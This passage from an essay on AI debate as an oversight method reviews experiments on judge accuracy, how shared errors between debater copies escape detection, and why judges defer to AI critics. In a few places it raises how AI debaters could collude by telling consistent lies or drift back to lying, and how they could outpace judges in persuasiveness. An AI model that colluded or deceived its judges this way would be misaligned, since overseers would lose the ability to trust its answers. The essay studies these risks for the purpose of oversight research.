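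Suppose the judge would be right on 92% of the 720 questions that both copies answer correctly, 70% of the 200 on which they naturally disagree, and 55% of the 80 that both get wrong. An experiment with assigned sides would measure the judge's accuracy as about 85%. In actual use, the judge would see only the 200 natural disagreements and get 70% of them right.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) gives some reason to expect a pattern like this. It points out that a debater assigned to the true answer may not believe it. If both copies know the true answer, the one defending the wrong answer is at a disadvantage, which makes the judge's job easier. If both believe the wrong answer, the one defending the true answer is at a disadvantage.

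Assigning sides can also make debates too easy to judge. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a project in which people with no programming experience judged arguments about what a piece of code would output. The researchers dropped that version of the project, mainly because models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wouldn't argue competently for wrong answers on easy questions.

### What the assigned experiments found

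Irving and colleagues first tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, couldn't see the image. An honest debater and a liar each named a digit, then took turns revealing single pixels. The judge recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, but the honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels.

Later experiments used language. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people debated questions about texts that the judges couldn't read in full, and the judges gave probabilities so they could express uncertainty. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models and compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. These are the judges' accuracies with the most persuasive models.

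| | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| **No help** | 60% | 48% |
| **Consultancy** | 78% | 54% |
| **Debate** | 88% | 76% |

The judges in that experiment couldn't see the story the questions were about, so part of the benefit came from debaters quoting the relevant passages. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also from 2024, added mathematics, coding, logic and questions combining text and images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers chose the consultant's side at random.

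That last condition matters a great deal, because a judge who always believes a consultant that must defend a wrong answer half the time will score 50%. In the 1,000-question example, a consultant free to choose its own answer would be right 82% of the time, and so would a judge who always believed it. Researchers call this second arrangement open consultancy. It is much harder to beat and closer to how people use AI.

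Many of these experiments used weak AI models in place of human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that such experiments may understate how much debate can help people, although its debates covered only ten scientific and technological discoveries.

### When debaters choose their own answers

In early 2026, Elasky and Nakasako let the debaters choose their own positions. In one format, two copies of GPT-5-mini each wrote a solution to a programming task and argued for it, and a weaker judge, GPT-5-nano, could accept both solutions, one or neither. When both solutions were wrong, the judge's verdicts were right 11% of the time, compared with 62% when the two copies argued without responding to each other. Across 16 conditions, debate did worse than consultancy in 11, the same in four and better in one.

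Faulty tests may explain much of the 11%, which would make it weaker evidence than it seems that judges can't catch shared errors. In one task, the description said that a series of dates included both endpoints, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries, but the hidden test required nine. Both debaters produced ten and the judge approved, so all three counted as wrong. After a review of all 1,140 tasks found problems in 57%, the researchers attributed debate's poor showing on this benchmark to such faults.

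In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran their next experiments on tasks with more reliable answers: programming-contest problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a second copy of it acted as critic, free to agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged the solution. Their counts show how often the two copies were both wrong on the same problem. The last column gives the accuracy that discrepant analysis would report for the proposer if a perfect arbiter settled the disagreements.

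| Proposer and critic | Critic agreed | Wrong, among agreed | Proposer's true accuracy | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro (logic)** | 70% | 12% | 63% | 71% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6 (logic)** | 79% | 26% | 61% | 81% |
| **Qwen3.5-122B (code)** | 77% | 9% | 74% | 81% |
| **gpt-oss-120B (code)** | 82% | 21% | 68% | 85% |
| **Qwen3.5-35B (code)** | 68% | 19% | 65% | 78% |

The 80% agreement and 10% error rate in the 1,000-question example are therefore realistic, and perhaps a little optimistic. The critics had read the proposer's solution before taking a position, which probably increased agreement. When they objected, the Gemini critic was right 97% of the time and the Opus critic 92%. But the Opus critic objected to only about half of the wrong solutions.

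These judges also gave verdicts on solutions that the critic had accepted, unlike a judge who only settles disputes. They rarely rejected a wrong solution that the critic had accepted. With Opus, the critic endorsed wrong solutions on 20.2% of the puzzles and the judge on 18.5%. With Gemini, both figures were 8.3%.

Debate nevertheless beat open consultancy for the stronger models. An update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), reports gains in the judge's accuracy on code of about 11 points for both Gemini and Opus and 7.6 points for the larger Qwen model. The other two pairs showed no clear gain. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added little.

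The update also shows how much the judges relied on the critic. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Harder questions must explain some of that drop, but Elasky and colleagues think the judges were probably accepting the critic's view without scrutiny.

Telling judges to be more suspicious can also cause errors. In some cases where the proposer and critic were both right, a judge told to verify everything reported a bug that didn't exist and rejected the solution. With a simpler prompt, the Qwen judge did better in consultancy and about the same in debate, which halved debate's measured advantage.

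Better ways of settling disputes don't address shared errors either, because two models that make the same mistake have no disagreement to settle. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes one such method, in which the models work together to reduce a disagreement to simple points that a weak judge can check, and reports an average improvement of 12.9% in judges' accuracy.

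### Whether training would break up shared errors

Supporters of debate can reply that these tests used models that haven't learned to debate. In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, agreeing on a wrong answer should be unstable. If both copies of the model give the same wrong answer, each can expect to win about half the time. If the judge sides with the truth in more than half of the disputes between a right answer and a wrong one, a copy that switches to the right answer will win more often, and training should reinforce the switch.

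This is a good argument, and it has no equivalent in medical discrepant analysis, where a laboratory test is not rewarded for exposing another test's mistakes. But it depends on several assumptions.

For a debate to expose an error, at least one debater has to be able to find it. Irving and colleagues recommend using the same network for both debaters, because a much stronger debater could make false claims that its opponent can't refute. But two copies of the same network also have the same gaps in their knowledge. Training can bring out objections that the network is able to make, but it can't reward an objection that neither copy ever produces.

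The judge also has to be right more than half the time on the shared errors, even if the judge's average across all disputes is high. In the 1,000-question example, the judge was right on 55% of the shared errors, which gives the truthful copy only a slight advantage. If people and models share a misconception, the figure could be 40%, and training would then reward the copy that repeated the mistake. Irving and colleagues raise this problem when they ask whether any argument would persuade a judge who already believes a false opening statement.

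Debaters trained to be honest may not stay honest. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, lose the ability to point out flaws because they no longer need it, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. They suggest that training against older versions of the opponent might prevent this, but isn't guaranteed to. They also warn against rewarding both debaters for appearing honest, because the debaters could then collude by telling consistent lies.

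Elasky and colleagues plan to train a proposer and a critic with rewards that are only partly competitive. When the two disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, neither gains, and both lose if they are wrong. This penalty would discourage shared errors if someone could detect them, but without an answer key it depends on a judge who tends to accept whatever the two agree on. One commenter objected that the design is closer to an elaborate grader than to adversarial debate, which is what research on overseeing untrustworthy systems most needs to test.

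Evidence from training models with debate is limited. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that this training made judges more accurate, but the debaters had to argue for the right answer exactly half the time, so the experiment couldn't show whether training makes shared errors less common. *debate with self play best of n optimization* notes that most public work uses debate to evaluate answers and little uses it as a training reward. It also raises the concern that on questions that are hard to verify, models will become more persuasive faster than they become more accurate.

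To test the argument, a researcher would need to use known answers to count shared errors before and after training. The apparent score would be misleading because it counts agreements as correct. Suppose training turned 40 of the 80 shared errors into disputes and the judge got 85% of all disputes right. True accuracy would rise from 89% to 92.4%, but the apparent score would fall from 97% to 96.4% because those 40 wrong answers would no longer be counted as correct automatically.

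### Judges who answer what they know

A judge can also miss errors by trusting the AI whenever the judge doesn't know the answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, looked for this habit in data from a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues. In that study, people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than people working alone or the model alone, which seemed to show that they could spot the model's mistakes.

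A simpler strategy could produce the same result. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 55%. The model gets 70% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model on the others, the team scores 40% + (60% × 70%), or 82%. The team scores higher than either member alone, but the person hasn't caught any of the model's errors on questions they couldn't already answer.

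Recchia and colleagues examined 399 conversations about factual questions from MMLU. People who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and people who sent none did best. This fits the simple strategy, though harder questions could also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern didn't appear in questions about long stories that people had no time to read, where prior knowledge would have been little use. Recchia and colleagues conclude that the strategy probably contributed to the 2022 result, but they don't claim it explains the whole result.

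They also ran two experiments with older OpenAI models. In the first, 192 people answered two-option questions after chatting with a model that was right 75% of the time on its own. They scored 69%. Those who also saw the model's arguments for both answers, a one-round debate with assigned sides, scored 73%, not significantly different from the model alone.

In the main experiment, 106 people saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answers. They scored 73% and the others 74%, so neither group did better than it would have by always accepting GPT-4's answer. After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones.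 Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI.

Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test with human judges and a leading model in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy. Elasky and colleagues later found gains, but with AI judges. The null results cover only simple methods, and Recchia and colleagues say these results are little evidence about longer debates.

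### Errors marked inside long solutions

A judge may also reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. If a proof fails at step 4 but the critic persuades the judge that step 9 is wrong, a study that scores only the final verdict will count this as a success. Both debaters may have accepted step 4, in which case they share an error even though the judge decided their dispute correctly.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains five datasets for detecting such cases. They consist of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with some additional material on law and surgery. Experts checked the solutions and recorded where the errors were or what was wrong. The science set has 191 correct and 191 flawed solutions to questions from GPQA Diamond.

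The researchers tested whether AI models could tell flawed solutions from correct ones, and separately whether they could identify the error. Some models did well on the first task and noticeably worse on the second. The hardest test used 294 arguments that reached the right verdict on whether a computer program worked but gave a faulty explanation. The best model identified the fault in 40% of them, and human experts did so in 26%. A study that scored only verdicts would have marked all 294 arguments as correct.

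Debate researchers could use these datasets to measure shared errors directly by giving two debaters a flawed solution and counting how often neither mentions the error the experts marked. The result might not apply to systems trying to deceive, since people or models inserted many of the errors on purpose. Experts also disagreed about some of the errors, and an AI model decided whether each description matched the expert's, so part of the gap between detecting a flaw and identifying it may come from the grading.
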